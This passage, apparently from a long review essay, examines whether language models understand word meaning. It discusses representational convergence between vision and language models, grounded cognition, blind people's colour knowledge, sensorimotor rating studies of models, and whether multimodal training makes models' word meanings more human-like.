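Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, show that this evidence is much weaker than it looks. With only 1,024 items, a vision model and a language model can pick the same neighbour because there is nothing closer. If the query is a photograph of a car, both may pick the only other car. With millions of pictures to choose from, the vision model picks a car seen from the same angle, and the language model picks a caption about the same make. As the collection grew from 1,024 items to 15 million, the share of neighbours the two kinds of model had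 in common fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, still shared between 0.35 and 0.62 of their neighbours in the larger collections. Longer captions increased agreement between vision and language models only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions cannot fully explain the low agreement. The two kinds of model agreed well on broad categories but much less on how to arrange the items within them.

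Some of the agreement between networks may also have nothing to do with the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models with random, untrained parameters were more similar to one another than trained models were, which suggests that a shared design accounts for a good part of the similarity. But *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) corrected for chance agreement and still found that vision and language models increasingly agree about which items are related, both locally and across the whole collection. The models agreed much less about the exact distances between items.

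The name also implies more than any of these measurements could support. Ramidi and Scharp accept that networks share structure but deny that this structure must reflect the fundamental nature of reality. Dragons don't exist, yet "dragon" sits near "serpent" and "monster" in English, its Portuguese equivalent has the same neighbours in Portuguese, and pictures of dragons resemble pictures of serpents. Cameras record the wavelengths that human eyes detect, usually from the height of a human head. Networks trained on such material could share structure because they have all learned how the world looks to people.

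### Matching pictures to words without a key

A stricter test is to withhold the captions altogether and see whether the arrangement of the pictures is enough to find the right words. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, did this with ten kinds of thing, including cats, dogs and aeroplanes. A vision model gave them the distances X_ij between the average pictures of each kind, and a language model gave them the distances Y_ij between the words. They then looked for the pairing π of pictures with words that made

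Σ (X_ij − Y_π(i)π(j))²

as small as possible. If the pictures of cats are close to those of dogs and far from those of aeroplanes, the right words should show the same pattern. There are 3,628,800 ways to pair ten words with ten kinds of picture, and a random pairing gets one in ten right on average. The best combinations of models got all ten right, even with a vision model that had learned from images alone. When the researchers also left it to a program to sort the pictures into ten groups, without any labels, up to 51.1 per cent of pictures ended up with the correct word.

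The method did worse with more categories, even though the researchers used the correct pairings to choose sets that would match well. This is a little surprising, because more words should provide more clues. Ramidi and Scharp cite work by Brett Roads and Bradley Love in which the correct pairing stood out more clearly as the number of concepts grew. But telling finer categories apart, such as two breeds of dog, depends on the very details that vision and language models arrange differently, and the search quickly becomes too large to complete.

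### Words learned through action

Text and photographs are both records that people made. In *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, Milano and Nolfi (2026) asked whether a network that used words to guide action would organise them in a similar way to networks trained on such records. Their simulated agent moved around a small grid containing coloured balls, boxes and keys. It received instructions such as "pick up the blue key" and a picture of the nearby squares, then chose among six actions, such as turning left or going forward. All the words started with identical vectors, so any differences between the vectors had to come from learning to act.

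The agent learned by imitation rather than trial and error. A program that could already carry out every instruction produced 10,000 demonstrations, and training adjusted the network to choose the same action as the program at each step. The agent's own mistakes had no consequences during training. After training, it completed 85 to 95 per cent of its tasks, depending on the type of task.

Milano and Nolfi then took all 108 instructions and compared each one's nearest neighbours in the agent's network with those in other models. Their main measure, precision@15, is the share of the 15 nearest neighbours that two networks have in common. The agent scored about 0.70 to 0.73 with LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek, three language models that predict the next token. These models scored 0.83 to 0.93 with one another, while random vectors scored about 0.13 with the agent. Milano and Nolfi see this as evidence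 that language, vision and action lead to partly shared structures of meaning.

The design of the instructions suggests a more modest reading. The 108 instructions combine six opening phrases, such as "go to" and "avoid", with three objects and six colours, so each instruction shares its opening phrase with 17 others. Two networks that grouped the instructions by opening phrase and arranged each group at random would share, on average, 15/17 (0.88) of each instruction's 15 nearest neighbours, but would agree on the single nearest neighbour only one time in 17.

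| Neighbours compared | Agent and LLaMA | Two networks that share only the grouping by opening phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| 15 | 0.70 | 0.88 |

The agent and LLaMA agree no more than these imaginary networks would, so a rough grouping of this kind could produce the whole result. It would still be interesting if learning to act and learning to predict text both led a network to group the "avoid" instructions together. But this is again agreement about broad categories, in a world with three kinds of object. Milano and Nolfi caution that their measures capture shared organisation and do not show that the agent and the language models understand the instructions in the same way.

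### More than one way to fit

Even a perfect match between two structures might not settle what a word is about, because a structure can fit the world in more than one way. Piantadosi and Hill say that a symbol means "and" only if it combines with the symbols for true and false in the right way. Suppose a system has two symbols, P and Q, and an operation that combines them. P combined with P gives P, and any combination that includes Q gives Q. If P means true and Q means false, the operation is "and", since a combination is true only when both parts are. But if P means false and Q means true, the same operation is "or". The relations among the symbols fit both readings equally well. Adding a symbol for "not" wouldn't help, because it turns P into Q and Q into P under both readings.

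Colour raises the same difficulty. Four colour words can be assigned to four colours in 24 ways. If red, yellow, green and blue are evenly spaced around a circle, eight of those assignments keep every distance between the words the same, including one that moves each word one place round, so that "red" goes with yellow. A model given only the distances could not tell which of the eight was right.

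One reply is that real structures are rarely so symmetrical. The most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue, so moving the colour words round the circle would put "light" and "dark" in the wrong places. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* (2023) tested how well colours can be matched using only their similarities to one another. It compared people's similarity judgements with those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, without using the colours' names. GPT-4's judgements aligned very well with those of people with typical colour vision, and GPT-3.5's aligned less well. GPT-4 also learned from images, so its result is not clean evidence about text. The same method failed to match people's judgements with distances in CIELAB, a standard colour space, even though the two were fairly strongly correlated. So even when two structures are very similar,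 it may not be possible to tell from the similarities alone which item in one corresponds to which item in the other.

Knowing what a few words refer to can also settle which of several equally good matches is right. Once someone has shown the learner something red and something yellow, only one of the eight arrangements of the colour circle is left. Ramidi and Scharp describe a simulation by Kaarina Aho and colleagues in which a learner had to match two new words with two new pictures by comparing them with words it already knew. It was right about 80 per cent of the time when it knew 21 words and about 90 per cent when it knew 83, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Ramidi and Scharp suggest that the octopus could do something similar with a camera, by trying out ways of fitting the pictures to the islanders' words, though it would then no longer be learning from text alone.

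Lopsided structures do not answer a deeper version of the objection. The mathematician Max Newman pointed out in 1928 that any collection with enough members can have any structure you like, if you are free to choose the relations. If we assign each colour its own locker in a railway station and call two lockers "close" when their colours look alike, the colour words fit the lockers exactly as well as they fit the colours. The words' arrangement therefore cannot be what makes them words for colours.

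A natural response, which Ramidi and Scharp give, is that red things influenced how people came to write "red" and lockers did not. On their account, patterns in people's experience caused the patterns in their texts and pictures, and words are about the things involved in that process. This is close to the causal history that Mandelkern and Linzen rely on, and it concedes the objection, since it uses that history rather than structure alone to determine what words are about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly says that the Platonic hypothesis needs a stronger criterion for what determines a representation's content.

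The objection is therefore a serious problem for anyone who thinks meaning consists only of relations among words, but Piantadosi and Hill do not hold that view. They can accept that something outside the model determines whether its word "red" is about colours or lockers, and still hold that the model has grasped much of what people know when they know the word. Some philosophers, such as Gilbert Harman, also count a concept's links with perception and action as part of its role. Those links would distinguish "and" from "or" in the earlier example if, say, a system marked a sentence with P when it saw that the sentence was true. On this view, a text-only model's concepts would also be less complete than a person's.

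### Is human language self-contained too?

In *LLMs show language does not describe reality*, a May 2026 essay, the cognitive scientist Elan Barenholtz says he thinks it is a mistake to look for something outside language, even in the case of people. He imagines archaeologists who find clay tablets in an unknown script, and an algorithm that correctly predicts the right side of each tablet from the left. He thinks language models have shown that our own language is predictable in the same way. A model places "red" near "blood", "firetruck" and "stop", with "no meaning stored inside", yet it can produce fluent language. Barenholtz concludes that human language also works mainly by generating what comes next, and that its meaning lies in the further words, images and coordinated action it produces rather than in facts it states about the world.

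In December Barenholtz extended the idea to perception in *LLMs show that perception doesn't reveal reality*. Most neuroscientists think the brain builds an internal model of the world. Barenholtz asks why it would need one if the signals from the senses already contain enough information to guide behaviour directly. He treats how far away a door looks as a cue for how to move through it, not as part of a picture of the room. He thinks language models don't store a model of the world either.

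Othello-GPT is a problem for this last claim, since it tracked the state of the board and used this to predict moves, even though the list of earlier moves already contained all the information it needed. An internal model can be a good way to produce behaviour.

The success of language models shows that text is far more predictable from other text than many people expected. It doesn't follow that people produce or understand language in the same way, since a process that depends on the world can leave a record that is predictable without reference to the world. A reader, John Bishop, objected in a comment under Barenholtz's May essay that the models have uncovered the structure of an archive, left by people who were using language to act together. Barenholtz's view also seems to make meaning depend on the world. Someone who hears that there is a chair in the living room may go and look for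 it, and if the sentence's meaning includes the images and actions it produces, it includes what that person expects to find there. That expectation will be wrong if the chair is missing, and further language can't change that.

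## Does knowing what words mean require senses and a body?

Someone who hears that there is a chair in the living room may picture it and be half ready to sit down. According to grounded cognition, a theory that the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou set out in 1999, reactions like these are a large part of knowing what "chair" means. If he is right, a model trained only on text lacks what human concepts are made of, however well it learns how words relate to each other.

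### Replaying experience

When a child meets a dog, she sees and hears it, strokes it, and feels delighted or frightened. According to Barsalou, her memory keeps traces of this activity in the brain systems that handle sight, hearing, movement and emotion. Traces of many dogs build up and become linked to the word "dog". When she later hears the word, her brain replays some of these traces, which Barsalou calls a simulation. Older theories held that the brain thinks in abstract symbols that keep nothing of how a dog looks or feels.

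The sentence "The egg is in the carton" does not mention the egg's shape. *Situation models, mental simulations, and abstract concepts in discourse comprehension* explains that a reader who stores only the stated facts has no reason to represent the shape. A reader who simulates the scene should represent a whole egg, and a different shape after reading "There was an egg in the skillet". When experimenters showed people a picture after such sentences, people recognised the egg faster if its shape matched the sentence. Brain recordings also support the simulation account. Kiefer and colleagues found in 2008 that words for things with distinctive sounds, such as "telephone", activated a brain area involved in hearing, about 150 milliseconds after the word appeared.

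The best-known finding about movement did not replicate. In 2002 Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak asked people to judge whether sentences made sense by moving a hand towards or away from their body. People were faster when the movement matched the sentence, for example when they moved their hand towards themselves in response to "Art handed you the pen". In one experiment with 35 people the effect was 155 milliseconds, on responses that took about 1.8 seconds. *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)* (Morey, Kaschak and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of a version of the experiment run in 18 laboratories with 1,278 people. None of the laboratories found a reliable effect, and the combined estimate was essentially zero. Glenberg and Kaschak both took part in the replication. This result concerns one method and does not affect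 the evidence from the egg pictures and brain recordings, but it shows the risk of relying on any single effect.

Even where the brain replays experience, the replay may not be part of understanding. The smell of coffee can make your mouth water, but you don't recognise coffee by salivating. Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza argued in 2008 that a word might first activate an abstract concept, from which activity spreads to sensory areas of the brain. The speed of the brain's response doesn't rule this out, since activity could spread quickly. Studies of brain damage provide better evidence. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which damage to the motor cortex impaired people's processing of action words. That suggests the motor system contributes something, although someone who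 becomes slower or less accurate with "kick" may still know what it means.

Some positions fall in between. Barsalou and colleagues later proposed that a word activates two systems. One quickly brings up other words that often occur with it and gives only superficial information. The other, usually slower, replays experience and supplies the real conceptual knowledge. A text-only model would then have something like the first system without the second. *Why Language Processing Recruits Modality Specific Brain Regions* describes this proposal but offers a rival explanation, that the brain's sensory regions help people model situations rather than understand words. On this view, you could know what "the egg is in the skillet" means without picturing it, and picture it only when you needed to know more, such as whether the yolk had broken.

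The cognitive scientist Trott writes in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)* that there is considerable evidence that people simulate what they read, but less convincing evidence that they need to do so to understand it. He adds that people with aphantasia, the inability to form mental images at will, plainly understand language. This suggests that understanding doesn't require simulation, but the evidence is weaker than it seems, because researchers don't yet know whether people with aphantasia show the same simulation effects without being aware of any images.

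Abstract words are another difficulty for the theory. Trott quotes an estimate by Gary Lupyan and Bodo Winter that five words of ordinary speech have a 95 per cent chance of including one as abstract as "freedom". Some defenders of grounding reply that people understand abstract things through physical ones. English speakers say that Christmas is approaching, for instance, and experiments suggest that people use their sense of space to think about time. Physical counterparts for "fun", "chance" or "especially" are harder to find.

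### What blind people know about colour

Research since the 1980s suggests that people born blind can understand colour words, though John Locke thought they could not. When they judge which colours are alike, their answers often correlate well with those of sighted people, though they vary more. This suggests that understanding "that car is red" does not require replaying an experience of red.

Trott describes a 2021 study in which Judy Kim and colleagues asked blind and sighted people what colour various things usually are, and how likely two things of the same kind are to be the same colour. Sighted people agreed with one another about particular colours more than blind people did, but the two groups did equally well on the second question. Both expected two strawberries or two fire engines to match more often than two pairs of trousers, and they gave similar reasons. They said fruit has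 its colour by nature, while people choose the colours of manufactured things for purposes such as visibility or taste.

Some of the blind participants thought that polar bears were black, to absorb heat in the cold, while most sighted people said white, for camouflage in the snow. These blind participants were wrong about the fur, but their explanation was sensible, and polar bears do have black skin. They clearly understood what colour is and how it can help an animal, which is much more than knowing that "polar bear" often appears near "white".

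Blind people's knowledge of colour does not show that a language model understands colour too. Kim, Marina Bedny and their colleagues argue that blind people fit what they hear into theories of how things work, and that text-analysis programs do not. Whether current models do something similar depends on their internal mechanisms, which mix shortcuts with more general methods. Emily Bender has also objected to the comparison. A person born blind has touched strawberries, felt the sun's heat and talked with people who could see what she was holding. Her knowledge of colour shows that someone can have the concepts that go with a sense she lacks, but she had other senses to build on, and a text-only model has none.

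### Starting with no senses, or with a few words

The philosopher David Chalmers went further in 2023, arguing that a being with no senses at all could still think. Such a being, which he called a pure thinker, could work through a proof in arithmetic or reflect that it exists, and neither thought seems to be about anything it would need to perceive. If he is right, a model's lack of senses is not enough to show that it doesn't think or understand.

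Chalmers's argument is about what is possible, and he does not conclude from it that today's models think. An empiricist would reply that we can imagine the pure thinker only because we already have concepts of number and self, which we may have got from counting things and moving about. Even if the pure thinker is possible, that gives us much more reason to think a being without senses could understand "seven is prime" than "the soup is hot". Most of what people say is like the soup sentence, in that it is about things somebody has perceived.

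Perhaps only a few words need a direct connection with experience. Harnad's learner understood "zebra" from "horse" and "stripes", and *Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels* describes language used in this way as second-hand experience. One can then ask how few words a person must learn directly before a dictionary can supply the rest. Take a dictionary of five words:

- *hill*: a small mountain
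- *mountain*: a big hill
- *big*: not small
- *small*: not big
- *foothill*: a small hill near a mountain

Suppose a reader already knows the little words "a", "not" and "near". The definitions of "hill" and "mountain" form a circle, as do those of "big" and "small", so she has to learn one word in each circle some other way. If someone shows her what "hill" and "small" mean, she can work out "big", then "mountain", then "foothill". Those two words are a minimal grounding set, which is the smallest set of words that includes at least one from every circle of definitions.

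Harnad and colleagues analysed real dictionaries in this way and found that the smallest such set was about 1 per cent of the words. Each dictionary has a huge number of sets of that size, so no particular list of words is essential. Because the sets are so small, people could in principle learn nearly all their vocabulary from definitions, which makes the gap between people and models look smaller in one way. But a text-only model has not learned even that 1 per cent through perception, and the smallest set for any dictionary with circular definitions always contains at least one word. The calculation also assumes that definitions convey meaning perfectly, but a reader who knows "lavender" only as "a pale purple" may not recognise the colour in a paint shop.

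### Asking models what bodies experience

Xu and colleagues tested how much of this bodily knowledge models had learned. They compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM and Google's Gemini with two large sets of ratings by English speakers. In one, 829 people rated words on seven dimensions not directly about a sense or movement, such as how good or bad, exciting or concrete the thing is. In the other, 3,500 people rated how much they experience things through six senses, including sensations inside the body, and through actions of five body parts, such as the mouth or the legs. The comparison covered about 4,442 words.

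The researchers gave the models the same instructions that people had received, except that they asked how much "human beings" experience something by smelling or moving. They made this change because the models, when asked about their own experience, answered that they had no body. The ratings therefore show what the models have learned about human experience. Even a perfect score would not have shown that the models had any experience themselves.

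For each dimension, Xu and colleagues calculated how well pairs of people agreed with each other and how well each model agreed with individual people. They then counted the cases in which they found no evidence that the model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

| Kind of dimension | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM | Gemini | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensory (7) | 4 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 16 of 28 |
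| Sensory (6) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 of 24 |
| Motor (5) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 20 |

The decline from the top row to the bottom is probably real. Xu and colleagues had far fewer pairs of people to compare on the sensory and motor dimensions, which should have made it easier for a model to pass because differences were harder to detect. The pattern changed little when they controlled for how concrete the words were. They suggest that people seldom describe movements in writing, or that knowledge of movement depends more on having a body.

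Matching a person in this test is easier than it sounds, however, because individual people are erratic. Suppose each person's ratings are the average opinion plus some quirks of their own, and that two people's ratings correlate at r. If a model's errors have nothing to do with those quirks, then

correlation of model with person = correlation of model with average × √r.

If two people's ratings correlate at 0.49, a model's ratings need to correlate with the average rating at only 0.70 to agree with each person as well as the two agree with each other. GPT-4 agreed with individuals' ratings of touch and hand movements slightly better than other people did. Yet its ratings correlated with the average at only 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for hand movements, compared with 0.93 for whether a word is good or bad.

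The researchers also compared how the models and people arranged words across several dimensions at once. "Pasta" and "roses" both have a strong smell, but pasta is more like noodles once taste and appearance count too. The GPT models' arrangements matched people's only slightly less well on the senses than on the non-sensory dimensions, but much less well on movement. The Google models did about equally badly on the senses and movement.

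GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, while the older GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text. Xu and colleagues therefore asked whether the newer models had improved most on the dimensions that correlate with sight. In people's ratings, for example, how easy a thing is to imagine has a correlation of 0.69 with how visual it is, whereas taste has almost no correlation with sight. Across the 18 dimensions, the strength of the correlation with sight accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and 26 per cent in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. The newer models also improved on touch, perhaps because people can often see what a thing would feel like.

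Images were only one of many differences between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the pattern does not prove that images caused the improvement. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performed comparably to GPT-4. Images may have helped GPT-4, but a model can evidently perform about as well without them.

Text contains more about the senses than the early models' ratings suggest. *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (Chen, Parti and colleagues, 2026) collected similar ratings from Mandarin speakers and predicted them from word vectors that a simple program had learned from Chinese web pages and news. The researchers fitted a linear formula to nine-tenths of the words and tested it on the rest. Its predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.62 on average, ranging from 0.39 for taste to 0.78 for sight. On a scale from 0 to 5, people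 rated "breakfast" 4.5 for taste, and the formula predicted 3.0. The researchers needed people's ratings to find taste in the vectors, much as the clerk with the umbrella sales needed someone to say which days were wet.

### Listing what comes to mind

In a rating question, the researcher chooses what the model considers. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) also tested what 21 models produced when they could choose for themselves. The test used abstract words, which many theorists of grounded cognition think people understand through feelings and social situations as well as the senses. "Art", for example, may bring to mind a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert.

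In the first experiment, the models had to list four things that came to mind for each of 293 words, as people had done in an earlier study. The instructions gave "hug, friends, joy, sun" as an example for "sympathy". Another language model then sorted the answers into four categories: things people sense or do (hug), social things (friends), internal states (joy) and verbal associations (sun). For each category, the researchers calculated its share of the answers to each word and correlated the model's shares with people's, then averaged the four correlations. To score well, a model had to mention feelings for the same words as people did, not just equally often overall.

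The best model scored 0.38. Two separate groups of people would score about 0.97 with each other, by the researchers' estimate. Three of the strongest models mentioned the senses about as often as people did, but they mentioned feelings and other internal states much less:

| | Internal states | Verbal associations | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32.5% | 26.0% | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.5% | 44.7% | 0.30 |
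| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.5% | 48.1% | 0.27 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.6% | 47.9% | 0.26 |

Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and the models resembled one another much more than they resembled people. In a second experiment, the task was to give five clues that would help a partner guess a word. The results were similar, with the best model scoring 0.37 on abstract words and people scoring 0.92.

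Chlapanis and colleagues tried several ways to close the gap. Asking for 12 answers instead of four raised Claude's score a little, but only to 0.35. Asking for the first things an ordinary person would think of slightly raised the scores of two of the three models. Asking the models to recall moments when they had personally experienced the thing made all three models' answers less like people's, perhaps because they had no such moments to recall. In the two model families where the comparison was possible, models that had only been pretrained scored somewhat higher, at 0.41 and 0.45, than the versions with further training. Training a model to be a helpful assistant may therefore account for some of the gap, but not most of it.

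The human ceiling probably makes the gap look larger than it is. In the first experiment the original words and answers were in German, while the models worked with English translations, so English speakers might not have reached 0.97 either. The sorting is also uncertain, since two of the researchers, working separately, agreed on only 69 per cent of the answers. Using their own sorting instead of the language model's barely changed the scores, but the original human answers had been sorted by a different method from either. Still, these problems are unlikely to explain a fall from above 0.9 to below 0.4 in both experiments. The figures also suggest that the gap extends to concrete words, on which the models scored only 0.36 to 0.53 and the ceiling was again 0.92, although Chlapanis and colleagues regard the gap as specific to abstract words.

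### Knowing something and bringing it to mind

The same 21 models did much better at rating words. Chlapanis and colleagues had them rate 751 nouns on 14 dimensions by scoring their agreement, from 1 to 7, with statements such as "I relate this word with human emotion". The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, correlated with people at 0.76 on average, against a ceiling of about 0.87. Because the rating and listing tasks used different sets of words, the researchers also compared results on the 93 words and three categories that the tasks shared. On these, the average model reached 78 per cent of the human ceiling in rating and 32 per cent in listing.

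The largest models rated the senses particularly well, with most of the leading ones scoring 0.84 or more. Qwen3 8B, a small text-only model, reached 0.81. Most of the 2023 models had rated the senses poorly, although they were tested on different words and questions. The newer models still rated movement poorly. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.88 on the senses but 0.12 on movement, and larger models were not reliably better at movement than smaller ones.

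The models' ratings show they have learned that "grief" has to do with feeling, but they tend not to mention this in their lists, where they aren't asked about it directly. Similarly, a man describing his home town might talk about the football club and the station and leave out the river, yet describe it accurately when asked. He knew about the river, but if everyone else from the town mentions it first, it must matter less to how he thinks of the place, or at least to how he talks about it.

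Chlapanis and colleagues found some support for this inside two versions of Google's Gemma 3. They looked for internal features, like Claude's for the Golden Gate Bridge, that became more active for words people rated as emotional, social or sensory. For most dimensions, the best features correlated with people's ratings at 0.6 to 0.8, even though the model was about to list properties, not rate words. Strengthening a feature linked to internal states in the smaller model raised the share of answers about those states by 9.4 percentage points. So the information was present and could affect the lists, but it normally influenced them less than it seems to in people.

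### Whether the gap is a gap in understanding

If one person lists "judge, law, scales, court" for "justice" and another lists "anger, relief, fairness, my brother's trial", nobody would say that the first has misunderstood the word. The listing task has no wrong answers. It also compares one model answering ten times with ten different people, and one person answering ten times might not match the group very well either. (Pooling the answers of all 21 models raised the score only to 0.39, so a lack of variety is not the main problem.)

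Rating errors are more serious, because some ratings are better than others. A model that gives kicking a low score for the legs is wrong about kicking. But a sighted person and a person born blind may also differ in how visual they find a word, and they can still talk about strawberries without confusion. A gap in ratings shows that a model lacks some knowledge of human experience. Whether it also lacks the word's meaning depends on how much of that experience is part of the meaning. If Barsalou is right that experience is a large part, even the lists would show that models grasp "justice" or "grief" less fully than people do. If replaying experience is a by-product of understanding, the lists would show only that models and people have different habits of association.

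A more direct test would check whether the missing knowledge causes models to make mistakes when they use words. Someone who understands "carry", "baby" and "shoelace" can tell that a woman holding a baby in both arms will have to put the baby down before she ties her shoe, even if they have never read about that situation. Researchers could put many new questions of this kind to models that rate movement badly. If those models answered as well as people do, their poor ratings would be a bad guide to what they understand about movement. If they failed mainly on questions about what a body can do, and succeeded on equally unfamiliar questions about money or law, that would be good evidence that lacking a body had limited their understanding.

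## Does training on images, video or action make a model's word meanings more human?

If a text-only model lacks some of what people know about kicking a ball or smelling coffee, training it on more than text might help. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly in knowledge related to sight, which hints that such training works, but the two models differed in many other ways. In other experiments, researchers have tried to isolate what pictures, video or action add.

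### How a model joins pictures to words

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learns by matching. It consists of two networks, one that turns an image into a vector and one that does the same for a caption. Training takes a batch of photographs with their captions and measures how well each photograph picks out its own caption. If v is the photograph's vector and u₁, u₂ and so on are the captions' vectors, caption i gets the probability

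p_i = exp(v · u_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(v · u_j / τ),

where v · u is the similarity of two vectors and τ sets how much small differences count. Suppose a photograph of a dog has a similarity of 0.30 with "a dog on a beach", 0.20 with "waves at sunset" and 0.10 with "a cup of tea", and τ is 0.07. The probabilities are then about 0.77, 0.18 and 0.04. Training adjusts both networks to raise the first number, and does the same in the other direction, from each caption to its photograph.

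Chatbots that accept pictures usually work differently. *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes three parts: an encoder that turns the image into vectors, a language model, and an interface between them. In one common design, the interface converts the image vectors into the form the language model uses for tokens. A photograph of a cup then enters the model as a sequence of vectors before the words "What is this?", and the model predicts the answer as it would any other text.

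A child's experience is unlike either kind of training. People write captions to describe pictures, but a parent may say "Are you hungry?" while the child is looking at a shoe. The child may be holding the shoe, turning it over or chewing it as she hears the words, and what she sees changes as she moves. According to *Selective Attention in Early Word Learning*, infants who hear an object's name during toy play tend to look at a single object, not at everything in view. A child also has a body to look after, as Kadambi and colleagues note, whereas a model can process the word "hunger" without needing food.

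Kadambi and colleagues think that this lack of a body affects performance. People easily recognise a human figure from a few dots marking the joints, but when the researchers slightly rotated such a picture, a model described it as a constellation. Later models did better, though in 2025 they still scored well below people on moving figures. These models had no body either, so at least part of the earlier failure must have had another cause.

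### Eagles, nails and crying babies

The experiments on mental simulation, such as the one with the egg in the skillet, can also be run on models. *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?* (Jones, Bergen and Trott, 2024) used materials from five of these experiments. Each item had two sentences and two pictures or sounds. "The ranger saw the eagle in the nest" implies folded wings and "The ranger saw the eagle in the sky" implies spread ones, though neither sentence mentions wings. Other items implied a colour (coffee with or without milk), an orientation (a nail hammered into a wall or a floor), an apparent size (a bottle nearby or farther off) or a volume (a baby crying in the next crib or down the hall).

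The main model, ImageBind, extends CLIP's method to sound and other kinds of data. Jones and colleagues checked whether a sentence's vector was closer to the matching picture or sound than to the mismatched one. To find out where the model went wrong, they also wrote plain descriptions, such as "The nail was horizontal", and compared them with the original sentences, the pictures and the sounds.

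| Feature | Original sentence matched to picture or sound | Plain description matched to picture or sound | Original sentence matched to plain description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | yes | yes | yes |
| Colour | yes | yes | no |
| Orientation | no | yes | no |
| Size | no | no | no |
| Volume | no | no | no |

ImageBind could therefore connect "horizontal" with a picture of a horizontal nail, but not with a sentence about hammering a nail into a wall. It missed size and volume even when the description stated them, perhaps because matching captions to pictures rarely depends on how near something is. The "no" for colour in the last column may only reflect the small number of colour items (12).

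The text-only model GPT-2 did not match the original sentences to the plain descriptions for any feature. Jones and colleagues take this as a sign that training on images helps. This evidence is weak because the difference between GPT-2 and ImageBind was not statistically significant. GPT-2 also dates from 2019, and a model might work out which way a nail points without giving the two sentences similar vectors.

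Jones and colleagues then reanalysed about 17,000 responses from the original experiments. People took 47 milliseconds longer, on average, when a picture or sound did not match what the sentence implied. ImageBind's similarity scores predicted some of the variation in people's response times for shape, but accounting for these scores left most of the delay unexplained.

The shape and colour results may mean that people don't need to replay any experience to connect an eagle in the sky with spread wings, since a network that only matches pictures with captions makes the same connection. Alternatively, such a network may be a rough working model of how the replay happens. The unexplained delay is a problem for both readings, since it suggests that people do something that ImageBind does not.

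Mixing words and images more inside the network might bring a model closer to people, but results from three models are inconsistent. ViLT, which processes words and image patches together from the start, predicted people's response times for shape better than CLIP did, even though it was trained on about 4 million pairs and CLIP on 400 million. BridgeTower, which mixes the two more than CLIP but less than ViLT, did worst of the three.

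### The same text, with and without visual training

A cleaner way to measure the effect of pictures is to compare a language model with a version of it that has had visual training, testing both on text alone. Roy, Wang and MacLellan (2026) did this in *Grounded Concreteness* with two sizes of Meta's Llama, using seven sets of questions on subjects such as school science, everyday physics and social situations. The smaller text-only model answered 68.0 per cent correctly, and the version with visual training 77.5 per cent. The larger pair scored 78.8 and 85.5 per cent.

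The researchers also scored each question for concreteness by averaging people's ratings of its words ("apple" ranks high and "justice" low). The vision models' advantage was largest on the most concrete questions. When Roy and colleagues asked the larger models to rate words for concreteness, the vision model's ratings were somewhat closer to people's, especially for concrete words. These results would be expected if pictures had improved the models' grasp of words for visible things, but concrete and abstract words may also differ in how often they occur in the training data.

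When Meta released these vision models in 2024, it said it had left the language model's parameters unchanged while adding vision, to preserve its text abilities. The versions with and without vision should therefore give almost the same answers to questions without pictures. A gap of seven to ten points may come from some other difference between the versions or from how the researchers ran them.

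*Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three other pairs of text-only and vision models with recordings of 52 people who read 148 sentences from science articles in a brain scanner. A camera tracked the readers' eyes, which often jump back to an earlier word. The researchers tried to predict these jumps from each model's attention, the weights that determine how much it draws on each earlier word. In the Qwen2 and DeepSeek pairs, the vision model predicted them slightly but reliably better. The third pair, Mistral and Idefics2, showed no reliable difference.

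Visual training made almost no difference to how well the models predicted activity across the whole cortex. In all three pairs, the difference was far smaller than the margin the researchers had set as negligible. But in the Qwen2 and DeepSeek pairs, the vision model did relatively better on sentences with more visual words, which is where visual training should help. This effect was small, accounting for 2.0 and 2.8 per cent of the variation between sentences.

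Even this advantage may not come from training on images. Wu and colleagues point out that the vision models had been trained on a further 225 billion to 1.4 trillion tokens, much of it text. Idefics2, the only vision model with no advantage, was also the one whose processing of text had changed least from its parent's. To separate the effect of images from that of extra training, someone would have to train a third copy of each model for just as long on text alone.

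### Learning words from a child's camera

Commercial models learn from far more pictures and captions than any child encounters. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one boy, Sam, wore on his head between the ages of 6 and 25 months. That was about 1 per cent of his waking hours, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Learns Words From a Human Baby’s Perspective, Using Headcam Footage*. The footage contained more than 600,000 video frames and 37,500 utterances, according to Popular Science's *How a baby with a headcam taught AI to learn words*.

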